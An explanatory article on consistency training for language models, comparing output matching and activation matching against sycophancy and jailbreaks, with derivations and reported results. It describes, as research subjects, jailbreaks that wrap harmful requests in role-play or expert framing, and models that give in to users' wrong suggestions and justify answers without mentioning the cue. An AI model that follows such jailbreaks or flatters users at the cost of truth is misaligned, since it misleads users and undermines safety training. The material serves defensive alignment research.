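# Self-generated targets in consistency training: output matching, activation matching and stale data

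## Paired prompts, self-generated targets and two kinds of stale data

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would respond to the same prompt without the cue. Suppose a user asks "What is 2+2?" and gives two options, (A) 5 and (B) 4. A model that knows basic arithmetic picks B. But if the user begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?", some models switch to A. To correct this, consistency training uses the model's answer to the first prompt as the target for the second, so the developer does not need to look up the right answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper this example comes from, calls the plain question the clean prompt and the version with the added cue the wrapped prompt.

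The switch from B to A is a case of sycophancy, which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, define as a model's tendency to conform to the user's stated or implied beliefs even at the expense of correctness. Sycophancy often starts before post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, though researchers usually blame that stage. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from 30 lines of open models. They planted a moral verdict in the assistant's side of a conversation, had the user disagree without offering evidence, and measured how much more often the verdict flipped than after a neutral remark. In most of the lines, disagreement already made a flip more likely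 before post-training. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of a flip rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when instruction-style text entered the data.

A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a framing, such as a role-play or hypothetical, to get past the model's refusal training. A model may refuse a direct request for help building a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Here the clean prompt is the bare request, and the good response to it is a refusal. Han and colleagues treat both sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance, because the added text changes the response when it should not. Such a failure can be hard to see in a single response. Someone who sees only the answer "A" cannot tell whether the model is sycophantic or bad at arithmetic. *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*,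 a 2026 conference paper, makes the same point about many other model failures.

### A fixed dataset of good answers

The standard repair is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of prompts and desired responses, then continue training the model to assign a higher probability to each desired response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), when given its prompt. They usually keep the pairs in a file and reuse it from one model to the next.

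Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built an early dataset of this kind. In one test, they asked Google's Flan-PaLM models for an opinion on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user opinion in the prompt, every model but the smallest disagreed with the sums close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing too.

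To train this out, they took labelled examples from 17 public language datasets and turned each into a true or false claim. For example, if a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, the claim that its sentiment is positive is true, and the claim that its sentiment is not positive is false. A template then added an invented professor of linguistics who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The target answer followed the dataset's label, regardless of the professor's opinion.

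Wei and colleagues also tested each model on 100,000 examples with the opinions removed, and discarded every example that the model got wrong. They reasoned that a model cannot learn to prefer the truth to the user's opinion if it does not know the truth. With this filter, the larger models reached near-perfect accuracy on the false sums, whether or not the prompt included a professor's opinion. Without it, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum even with the filter. On questions that have no correct answer, such as political ones, the trained models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often.

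This approach depends on ground truth, because somebody had to label the film review. Consistency training doesn't need the label. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that trains on the model's words. Its target is the model's own response to the prompt without the bias, and nobody has to check whether that response is true. Wei and colleagues' filter also looks at what the model does on the clean prompt, but it discards the questions the model gets wrong. Consistency training can keep those questions, and it then teaches the model to give the same wrong answer with and without the cue, which removes the sycophancy without correcting the error.

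### Specification staleness and capability staleness

Irpan and colleagues also object that stored answers go out of date. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes its guidelines for how the model should respond, so that the old dataset now trains the model on an abandoned policy. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to discuss drug doses, and its staff write several thousand refusals to dose questions in jailbreak wrappers. A year later, the company decides that the assistant may repeat whatever is printed on the packaging. The refusals are still well written, but many of them now train the model to break the rules.

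Capability staleness occurs when training on answers from an older, less capable model degrades a newer one. Suppose the same company has kept a small model's answers to ten thousand physics problems. Most are correct, but the reasoning is thin and a few use the wrong unit. If the company uses these answers to train a much stronger successor to resist users' wrong suggestions, the successor may well learn to resist them but also pick up the thin reasoning.

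A dataset can be stale relative to the model being trained or to the guidelines in force, and its age alone does not determine either. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own responses, so the data were fresh for that model. Irpan and colleagues later trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models on the same responses, as a deliberate example of data that are stale in both senses. Data can also be stale in only one sense. For example, answers by human experts might stay good enough for several generations of models but become outdated after a single policy change.

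Some stored answers probably hardly go out of date at all. Wei and colleagues' targets are single lines naming option A or B, and the sentiment of a film review does not depend on anyone's guidelines. A long response has far more in it that can go out of date, including its tone, its reasoning and its choice of what to refuse. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether capability staleness is a gap in benchmark performance, a difference in style or something else. They also apply the label "stale data" to any target that the current model did not write, including expert answers, which is broader than their definitions of the two harms.

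*SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' specifications as long, frequently revised documents, and the manual work of turning them into training data as slow, brittle and expensive. Its method still uses a dataset but automates its production. The software samples 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published specification, has one model try to provoke another into violating them, and then asks the target model for a compliant response with the rules in its prompt. When the rules change, the developer can run the process again.

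Consistency training could make it easier to update a model when its developer's policy changes. In a blog post about their paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues note that developers change their minds about which queries a model should refuse and about its tone, for instance whether it should be deferential or straightforward. If the developer has already changed the model's behaviour on clean prompts, the next batch of self-generated targets will follow the new policy without anyone rewriting a dataset. They infer this advantage from the design of the method and say that their experiments do not capture it.

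### Where the target comes from and what training matches

Where the target comes from is a separate choice from what is trained to match it, though the two are easy to confuse. The target may come from a person, another model, or the model in training when it sees the clean prompt. Output matching, or bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the words of the response to match the target. Activation matching, or activation consistency training (ACT), instead trains the model's internal activations, specifically the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compare these two methods with two later variants, one matching attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on the others) and the other matching the rate at which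 the model gives the answer that the cue suggests.

| Method | Source of the target | What training matches |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' synthetic claims | Labels in public datasets | A one-line answer |
| Fine-tuning on stored responses | People or another model | The words of the response |
| Output matching (BCT) | The same model on the clean prompt | The words of the response |
| Activation matching (ACT) | The same model on the clean prompt | Residual-stream activations |
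| Attention matching (AttCT) | The same model on the clean prompt | Attention patterns over the question |
| Rate matching (RMCT) | The same model on the clean prompt | How often the model gives the suggested answer |

Output matching differs from fine-tuning on an older model's responses only in the source of its targets, and from activation matching only in what training matches. Activation matching and fine-tuning on old responses differ in both ways, so if a study compared them and found a difference, either could be responsible. The two choices are also not fully independent. Any model can train on any other model's text, but a vector from inside one network has no defined meaning inside another, so activation matching more or less requires a self-generated target.

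Self-generated targets also go stale. Han and colleagues point out that the usual procedures generate the targets once, before training starts, and then keep them fixed while the model changes. If the team saves those responses and reuses them on a later model, they become a fixed dataset like any other.

### What the method takes for granted

The central assumption is that the model behaves well on the clean prompt, because consistency training spreads existing behaviour to more prompts and adds no good behaviour that was missing. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the model's original behaviour was safe. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this concern, reporting that consistency methods generally amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had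 fine-tuned to misbehave. Although the targets are self-generated, the method still relies on human judgement to choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and set up the filter.

The idea itself is older than work on the safety of language models. It descends from consistency regularisation, a technique for training classifiers when labels are scarce, which penalises a model if its prediction changes under a small disturbance of the input. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used realistic disturbances. For text, one of these was to translate a passage into another language and back, which yields a paraphrase. Their training objective has two parts:

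$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x_1)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x_2,\hat{x}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(y \mid x_2)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})\big)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary training on labelled examples x₁ with correct label y\*. In the second, x₂ is an unlabelled example and x̂ its paraphrase, and the cross-entropy CE is lowest when the model makes the same prediction for both. Here θ̃ is a fixed copy of the current weights θ, so training moves the prediction on the paraphrase towards the prediction on the original, and not the reverse. The factor λ, usually 1, sets the weight of the second part. With only 20 labelled film reviews, this method reached an error rate of 4.20% on the IMDb sentiment dataset and beat the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000. Output matching keeps the pairing and the use of the model's own prediction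 as the target. But it lacks the first part, so no correct labels constrain the model, and it usually samples its targets once, whereas Xie and colleagues recompute theirs at every step.

In their theoretical analysis, Xie and colleagues also assume that the disturbance preserves the label, as a paraphrase of a glowing review normally does. The corresponding assumption for language models, that the cue is irrelevant, is less safe. A user's opinion does not change what 2+2 is, but users are sometimes right, and a model that is unsure of an answer might do well to listen. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with all four matching methods and found that cues naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues naming a wrong one. Some loss is unsurprising, since a model minimises all four objectives by ignoring the cue. The developer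 decides which cues should be ignored when building the pairs, and the training gives the model no way to judge this for itself.

### Measuring the gain and the cost

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Irpan and colleagues use accuracy on the unmodified questions to measure general capability, and therefore capability staleness. To measure sycophancy, they insert a user's wrong suggestion into the questions and count how often the model avoids it. A model that had only learned to contradict users would score well on this sycophancy test, because the user's suggestion is always wrong.

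The main measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the behaviour the attacker wants. The rate applies only to the attacks tested, and a defence that works against a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. A model can also reach a rate of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also report over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Wang and colleagues give the share of these requests that the model refuses, where lower is better, while Irpan and colleagues give the share it answers, where higher is better.

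The over-refusal figures are less certain than the attack figures. Irpan and colleagues tested attacks on 1,068 prompts from one benchmark and 2,040 from another, but over-refusal on only 86 and 105. On the set of 86, the 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash answered before any consistency training runs from 82.6% to 95.3%, so a change of a few points there means little. Gemini scored the responses using another prompt. When the researchers labelled a sample of deliberately difficult cases by hand, they agreed with 91% of its verdicts about harmful compliance and 79% of those about refusals of harmless requests. The scoring also ignores answer quality, so a useless reply to a harmless question counts as a success if it is not a refusal.

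## Output matching: GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on its own unbiased reasoning

Chua and colleagues developed output matching to address misleading explanations from language models. Many models answer questions better if they first write out their reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A person can check the reasoning for mistakes, but this only helps if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and others found that a cue in the prompt can lead a model to change its answer and justify the new one without mentioning the cue. Chua and colleagues call this biased reasoning.

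In one example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. When given a cue pointing to B, it reasoned that the oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and chose B. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might well accept it, so the researchers treat the fault as inconsistency between the two.

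### From a clean prompt to a training pair

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question without a cue and sample a response from the model's initial weights.
2. Add a cue to the question to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Pair the wrapped prompt with the response from step 1.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the target's tokens a low probability.

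One training question asks for the date a week before 12 March 2002. On the clean prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo worked through the subtraction and chose option D, 5 March. The wrapped prompt adds "If you ask me, my answer would be E", and the target is still the reasoning that ends in D.

Chua and colleagues made 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. The questions came from the public datasets ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard. With written reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 91.1% of the easier ARC questions right but only 58.6% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions, so many of the targets were wrong.

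In every training cue, the user suggests an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and the researchers added a negated version ("I don't think the answer is...") and varied the cue's position in the prompt. They picked the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right and the model could not succeed by always contradicting the user. The wrapped prompts also reword the instruction to reason or to answer directly, so the paired prompts differ in more than the cue.

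To keep the model good at following instructions, the researchers added another 10,000 examples with prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the responses to these prompts, so all the training targets were its own. For the control, they fine-tuned the original model on clean prompts paired with its own responses to them, using the same mixture and number of tokens. They ran each kind of training eight times and averaged the results.

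Output matching is a form of recontextualization, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. In recontextualization, a model responds to a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained to give the same response to a prompt that permits it. Irpan and colleagues point out that in output matching, the clean prompt corresponds to the discouraging prompt and the wrapped prompt to the permissive one. However, a clean prompt only lacks the cue and need not discourage anything.

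### What the loss does

Write $p_0$ for the model before training, $p_\theta$ for the model during training, $c$ for the clean prompt, $w$ for the wrapped prompt and $y$ for a response. The targets are samples from $p_0$ on the clean prompt, so the expected loss for one pair of prompts is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid c)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid w)\big]$$

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Adding and subtracting $\log p_0(y\mid c)$ inside the expectation splits the loss into two terms:

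$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid c)}\big[-\log p_0(y\mid c)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_0(y\mid c)}{p_\theta(y\mid w)}\right]$$

The first term is the entropy of the original model's responses to the clean prompt, which measures how varied they are. It does not depend on θ, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid w))$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the same mix of responses to the wrapped prompt as the original model gave to the clean one, including the same mistakes at the same frequency.

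If the targets come from another source $q$, such as a human expert or an older model, the same algebra shows that the loss is a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid w))$. The loss is lowest when the model copies $q$, whether $q$ is better or worse than the model. Training on another model's answers is a kind of distillation, which Thinking Machines' blog post *On-Policy Distillation* describes as training a student model to match a teacher's output distribution. When a developer reuses an old model's answers, the old model is the teacher, even if the student is stronger.

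Now suppose the prompt stays the same, so that $w=c$, and training has not yet begun. The expected gradient, which gives the direction and size of the first update, is

$$\nabla_\theta L\Big|_{\theta_0}=-\sum_y p_0(y\mid c)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid c)\big|_{\theta_0}}{p_0(y\mid c)}=-\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid c)\Big|_{\theta_0}=-\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

When a model starts training on its own responses to the same prompt, the average gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are. In output matching, the useful signal at the start therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two prompts.

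This result requires samples drawn in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Chua and colleagues did this by sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it produces only one response per prompt. Training on that response makes it more likely, even if the prompt is unchanged.

The result also no longer holds if the developer filters responses. Keeping only responses from an accepted set $A$ changes the expected gradient at the start to $-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(A\mid c)$, so training makes the model more likely to produce acceptable responses. The developer may want this, but the target is then no longer the model's ordinary behaviour. If the developer instead discards whole questions without looking at the sampled responses, the expected gradient for each remaining question is still zero.

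The control run nearly matches this case of an unchanged prompt. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not yet let users turn off the loss on prompt tokens, so both models also learned to predict the prompts, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had not written. The derivation covers only the responses. Training on a finite batch of samples also changes the model somewhat randomly, even when the expected gradient is zero. The control did change, and Chua and colleagues do not isolate the reason.

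### An invented example

Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly 90% of the time on the clean prompt, but only 40% of the time once a user has suggested a wrong option. If we ignore the wording and count only whether the answer is right, the divergence at the start of training is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.55\text{ nats}$$

The full loss starts at about 0.88 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), of which 0.33 is the constant. Training can remove the other 0.55 by raising the model's accuracy on the wrapped prompt to 90%.

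Suppose the developer has stored answers from a weaker model that gets the question right 70% of the time. The table also shows the targets that greedy decoding would produce.

| Source of the targets | Divergence at the start | Accuracy on the wrapped prompt at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples on the clean prompt | 0.55 nats | 90% |
| The weaker model's samples | 0.18 nats | 70% |
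| The model's own most likely answer | 0.92 nats | 100% |

In this example, the simplest form of capability staleness, the weaker model's answers still help because 70% is better than 40%. A developer who measured only resistance to wrong suggestions would see a clear improvement and might not notice the missing 20 points. But if the next model already gets the question right 80% of the time despite the suggestion, training on the same stored answers will pull it down to 70%. It may also lower the model's accuracy on the clean prompt, since the same weights produce both responses.

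Greedy decoding looks best in the table only because the model's most common answer happens to be right. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, greedy targets would train it to give that answer every time. Filtering for correct answers would avoid this but require labels.

### One training bias and eight held-out biases

Chua and colleagues tested the model on nine biases. For most of them, they used 600 questions, 150 from each of four datasets held out of training: LogiQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Every test cue pointed to a wrong answer.

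The researchers measured how often the model chose the answer that the cue favoured, then subtracted how often the original model chose it on the clean prompt. They call the difference the biased reasoning rate. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the user's wrong suggestion 35.5% of the time, but chose the same option 12.5% of the time without the suggestion, so its rate was 23%. Two biases, Are You Sure? and Positional Bias, have no single favoured answer, so for these they counted how often the model changed its answer.

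| Bias | What could mislead the model | Original | Control | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer (used in training) | The user suggests an option | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Are You Sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Post Hoc | The conversation shows a wrong answer as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong Few-Shot | An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
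| Wrong Argument | The user pastes in someone else's case for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Squares | A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Hindsight | In the examples, good bets always paid off and bad ones lost | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Distractor Fact | The prompt includes trivia about a wrong option's first letter | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Positional Bias | Two texts for the model to compare swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
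| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The paper's two headline figures are relative reductions in this rate. On new questions with the training bias, the rate fell by 86%, from 23% to 3%. Across the eight biases the model had not trained on, the average rate fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%. The control also lowered the rates, by 28% and 12% respectively. Output matching's rates were about 81% and 29% lower than the control's, which is a fairer estimate of what the pairing itself contributed.

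Accuracy is a more direct check on the derivation. When the user suggested a wrong option, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 48.0% of the questions correctly before training and 59.0% afterwards. The original model scored 61.7% without a suggestion, so output matching closed most of the gap to the model's own clean-prompt accuracy, where the loss is lowest.

Results differed widely across the held-out biases that make up the average. The model became much less likely to give in when the user asked "Are you sure?" or when an earlier example contained a wrong answer. It improved far less when it had to explain a wrong answer attributed to itself, even though this bias, like the one in training, states an answer outright. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the variation. They suspect that Wrong Argument is difficult because the model copies faulty reasoning steps from the prompt, whereas most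 of the other cues only draw it towards an option.

Positional Bias hardly changed. The method is inherently limited here because two texts always have to appear in some order, so there is no clean prompt to take a target from and no added text for the model to learn to ignore.

When Chua and colleagues trained with only one wording of the user's suggestion rather than a variety, the average reduction on held-out biases was 20% instead of 37%, not far above the control's 12%. *Treat Bias as Noise*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes reinforcement learning for this problem, arguing that supervised fine-tuning changes surface behaviour and fails to generalise. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo count against the strongest form of that claim, since training on one cue helped with several very different ones. They also give it some support, because the benefit depended heavily on the wording of the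 training cue and disappeared where there was no cue to ignore.

Chua and colleagues also checked whether the training reduced biased reasoning that was persuasive. They read 971 responses to MMLU questions without knowing which model had written them, and rated the reasoning in every biased one. In one coherent but wrong response, the model reasoned that a falling stock of capital goods would promote growth, because it might mean businesses were investing in more efficient technology. Responses that were both biased and coherent made up 27.2% of the original model's output, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% after output matching. Such responses are probably the best argument for a method without labels, since a human rater could easily approve them.

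Most of the benefit did not require written reasoning in the targets. In another run, the researchers attached cues only to examples with bare answers, then tested the model with written reasoning. The average rate on held-out biases was 29.9%, compared with 26.6% for the main model. A developer who must store targets might accept the slightly weaker result, since short answers become outdated more slowly.

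### Costs and limits

Output matching did little harm to general ability. Chua and colleagues give two sets of figures for accuracy on clean prompts with written reasoning. In one, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5% after output matching and to 61.1% in the control. In the other, it fell from 61.7% to 59.4% and 59.9% respectively. These drops are within the margins of error, and the control's accuracy also fell, so the cause is more likely fine-tuning in general than the cues. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored out of 10, the model scored 8.41 after training, up from 8.35. When trained without the added instruction examples, it scored slightly below the original model.

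Performance fell most clearly on tasks where the user wants something that looks wrong, such as repeating a text exactly, including its small mistakes. Average accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0% with output matching and to 49.5% in the control. Chua and colleagues think the model learned to ignore misleading suggestions and then also began ignoring instructions that only look misleading.

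Training on far fewer consistency pairs seems to avoid most of this drawback. In one run, only 2% of the 100,000 training examples were consistency pairs, and the rest were instruction examples. The reduction on held-out biases was nearly as large, at 34%, and accuracy on the tasks with deliberate mistakes was 49.9%, about the same as the control's. However, this run did not reduce Hindsight bias, so using fewer pairs is not quite equivalent.

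The training also did not make the model consistent in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to disregard certain kinds of added text, but its answers still depended on how a question was phrased. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each test question and measured the entropy of the model's answers across them, where zero means the same answer every time. The original model scored 1.01 bits, and both trained models scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

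Chua and colleagues also inspected 1,040 biased responses by hand and found that the models almost never mentioned the cue. The original model acknowledged the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases, and the trained model in none. These rare mentions cannot explain the fall in biased reasoning.

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues used the responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for its own training in 2024 as the stale data in their test on Gemma and Gemini.

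## Activation matching: from patching Gemma 2 to a training loss

Output matching trains a model's words without specifying how the network produces them. Irpan and colleagues proposed activation matching to train the computation directly. They first checked on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, that restoring the clean prompt's activations would reduce sycophancy.

### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At token position $t$, after layer $l$, it is

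$$h_{t,l}=e_t+\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(a_{t,i}+m_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_{t,i}$ is what the attention part of layer $i$ adds, and $m_{t,i}$ is what its MLP adds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Only attention moves information between positions, and in models of this kind each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a user writes "I like answer A" before a question, the opinion can affect how the model processes the question only if attention carries information from the opinion's tokens to later tokens. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A trace of the opinion can therefore last until the final layer, where the model converts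 the vector at the prompt's last position into probabilities for the first token of its response.

### Patching Gemma 2 2B

Activation patching overwrites some of a network's activations during one run with activations saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the first prompt, then patches some of them into a run on the second. If the model now leans towards "Paris" instead of "Rome", those activations carried information about the landmark.

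Irpan and colleagues recorded Gemma 2's activations on clean MMLU questions and inserted them into runs on wrapped prompts, which contained the same questions with a wrong suggestion added. A wrapped prompt might begin "A math expert usually answers (B)". The patching stopped when the model began its response.

| Layers patched | How often Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
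| All layers | 86% |

The researchers concluded that consistent activations can reduce sycophancy, and that enforcing consistency at every layer is better because it gives the cue fewer ways to influence the answer. They treated patching as a simulation of a model that had learned to match the clean activations perfectly. It is not a practical defence, because it needs a clean version of every prompt and a deployed model receives only the wrapped one.

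They give two possible explanations for the remaining 14%. The model may have got the fact wrong, or it may have attended to the cue while writing its response, after patching had stopped. Factual errors could account for nearly all of the 14%. Gemma 2 2B answers 61.0% of the unmodified MMLU questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose each one 13% of the time without a cue. The 86% may therefore be close to the best result that clean activations could give.

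The paper is inconsistent about which token positions Irpan, Turner and colleagues patched in the pilot. According to the main text, they patched all positions in both prompts, after left-padding the prompts to the same length. But according to the figure caption and their blog post, they patched only the suffix that the two prompts share.

The results fit the narrower version better. If the cue comes first, patching every position overwrites it with activations from padding, leaving the model little of the cue to attend to while it writes. Patching layer 20 at every position should also make all later layers repeat the clean run almost exactly, up to and including the prediction of the first response token. It would then be hard to explain why patching layer 20 alone did so much worse than patching all layers. If the researchers left the cue's positions unpatched, attention in the layers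 after 20 could read the cue again, which would explain the difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda also explain that patching clean activations into a run on an altered prompt tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, but not whether they are necessary. The result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment. The pilot therefore gives good reason to think that matching activations would remove most of this small model's sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, but it does not show whether training can produce the match.

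### The activation loss

Activation matching trains the network to produce the clean activations by itself when it receives the wrapped prompt. As before, $c$ is the clean prompt, $w$ the wrapped prompt and $\theta$ the weights in training. The loss for one pair of prompts is

$$L_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N|S|}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in S}\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(w)-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(c)\big)\right\|^2$$

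The squared distance inside the sum compares two residual-stream vectors at the same layer and token by adding up the squared differences between their entries. The loss then averages these distances over all $N$ layers and over the set $S$ of matching token positions, so a long question does not automatically produce a larger loss than a short one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) sums over layers and positions instead, so a loss weight tuned for one version would not suit the other.

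The weights $\theta_0$ are those of the model before training, so the clean activations are a fixed target. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks them as constants. The stop-gradient is redundant here because the activations come from a frozen model.

Freezing the reference model keeps the target activations fixed, so training can't lower the loss by changing them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general formula for consistency training that compares two results from the same current weights. Without a stop-gradient, a model could reduce such a loss by moving its clean activations towards the wrapped ones, becoming sycophantic on both prompts. It could even reduce the loss to zero by producing the same activations for every prompt. A stop-gradient alone would remove the direct incentive to do this, but the target would still move as the weights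 changed.

The loss does not directly protect the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, because training runs the current weights only on wrapped prompts. Shah and colleagues therefore add a second term that pairs each harmless prompt with itself. The distance for each pair starts at zero and rises if training changes how the model processes the prompt.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (1.6, −0.3) on the wrapped one. The squared distance is

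$$(1.6-1.0)^2+(-0.3-0.5)^2=0.36+0.64=1.0$$

Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.0001, so this pair of vectors would contribute 0.0001. Before weighting, the gradient with respect to the wrapped vector is (1.2, −1.6), so a gradient descent step lowers the first entry and raises the second, moving both towards the clean values. If training halves both gaps, the wrapped vector becomes (1.3, 0.1) and the squared distance falls to 0.25.

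Real vectors are much longer. With 2,000 entries that each differ by 1, the squared distance is 2,000, and a weight of 0.0001 reduces the loss to 0.2. Irpan and colleagues chose this weight for activation matching, compared with 1 for output matching, because it worked well across model sizes. They note that even small gradients from activations can change behaviour a lot. Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying a loss by a constant. In principle, the weight therefore matters most when a developer adds the activation loss to another loss.

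### Why the loss covers only the shared suffix

When Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at all token positions, training diverged. They then limited the loss to the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts, and training became more stable. A likely reason for the divergence is that the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so a loss over every position has to match them to something else, such as padding or unrelated words.

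To find the suffix, Shah and colleagues put both prompts into the model's chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They then work backwards from the last token of each prompt until the tokens differ. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the suffix includes the whole question and its options.

If the user gives the opinion after the question, the shared suffix contains only the closing tokens of the template. The question is also the same in both prompts, but matching its activations would teach the model nothing, because the question's tokens come before the cue and cannot attend to it, so their activations already agree. Irpan and colleagues took their sycophancy data from Chua and colleagues, who varied the position of the cue, so the length of the suffix presumably varied a good deal between pairs.

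Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix rule makes activation matching less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end. One such jailbreak in their appendix puts the harmful request in the middle and ends with a reminder to stay in character. The method still reduced such attacks in practice. Prompts always share some suffix because they all end with the same end-of-sequence token.

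The suffix is usually very short in Shah and colleagues' work. In one of their examples, the clean prompt asks for instructions for making explosives, and the wrapped prompt rewrites the request as a question from a chemistry professor. The two requests share no closing words, so the suffix is only about six tokens long. These tokens end the user's turn, start the assistant's turn and, in reasoning models, open the reasoning section.

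Even so short a suffix can have a large effect, because the model predicts the first token of its response, $y_1$, from the last position of the prompt. If the final-layer vector there matches the clean one exactly, and training has not changed how the model converts vectors into probabilities, then

$$p_\theta(y_1\mid w)=p_0(y_1\mid c)$$

This guarantee covers only the first response token. To predict the second, the model processes the first, which can attend to the cue, and the activation loss doesn't constrain the activations there. Output matching trains the whole response. The difference matters little if the response is a single letter, but over a long response, activation matching depends on a good start and on the retrained attention continuing to ignore the cue.

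### Which parameters and layers to train

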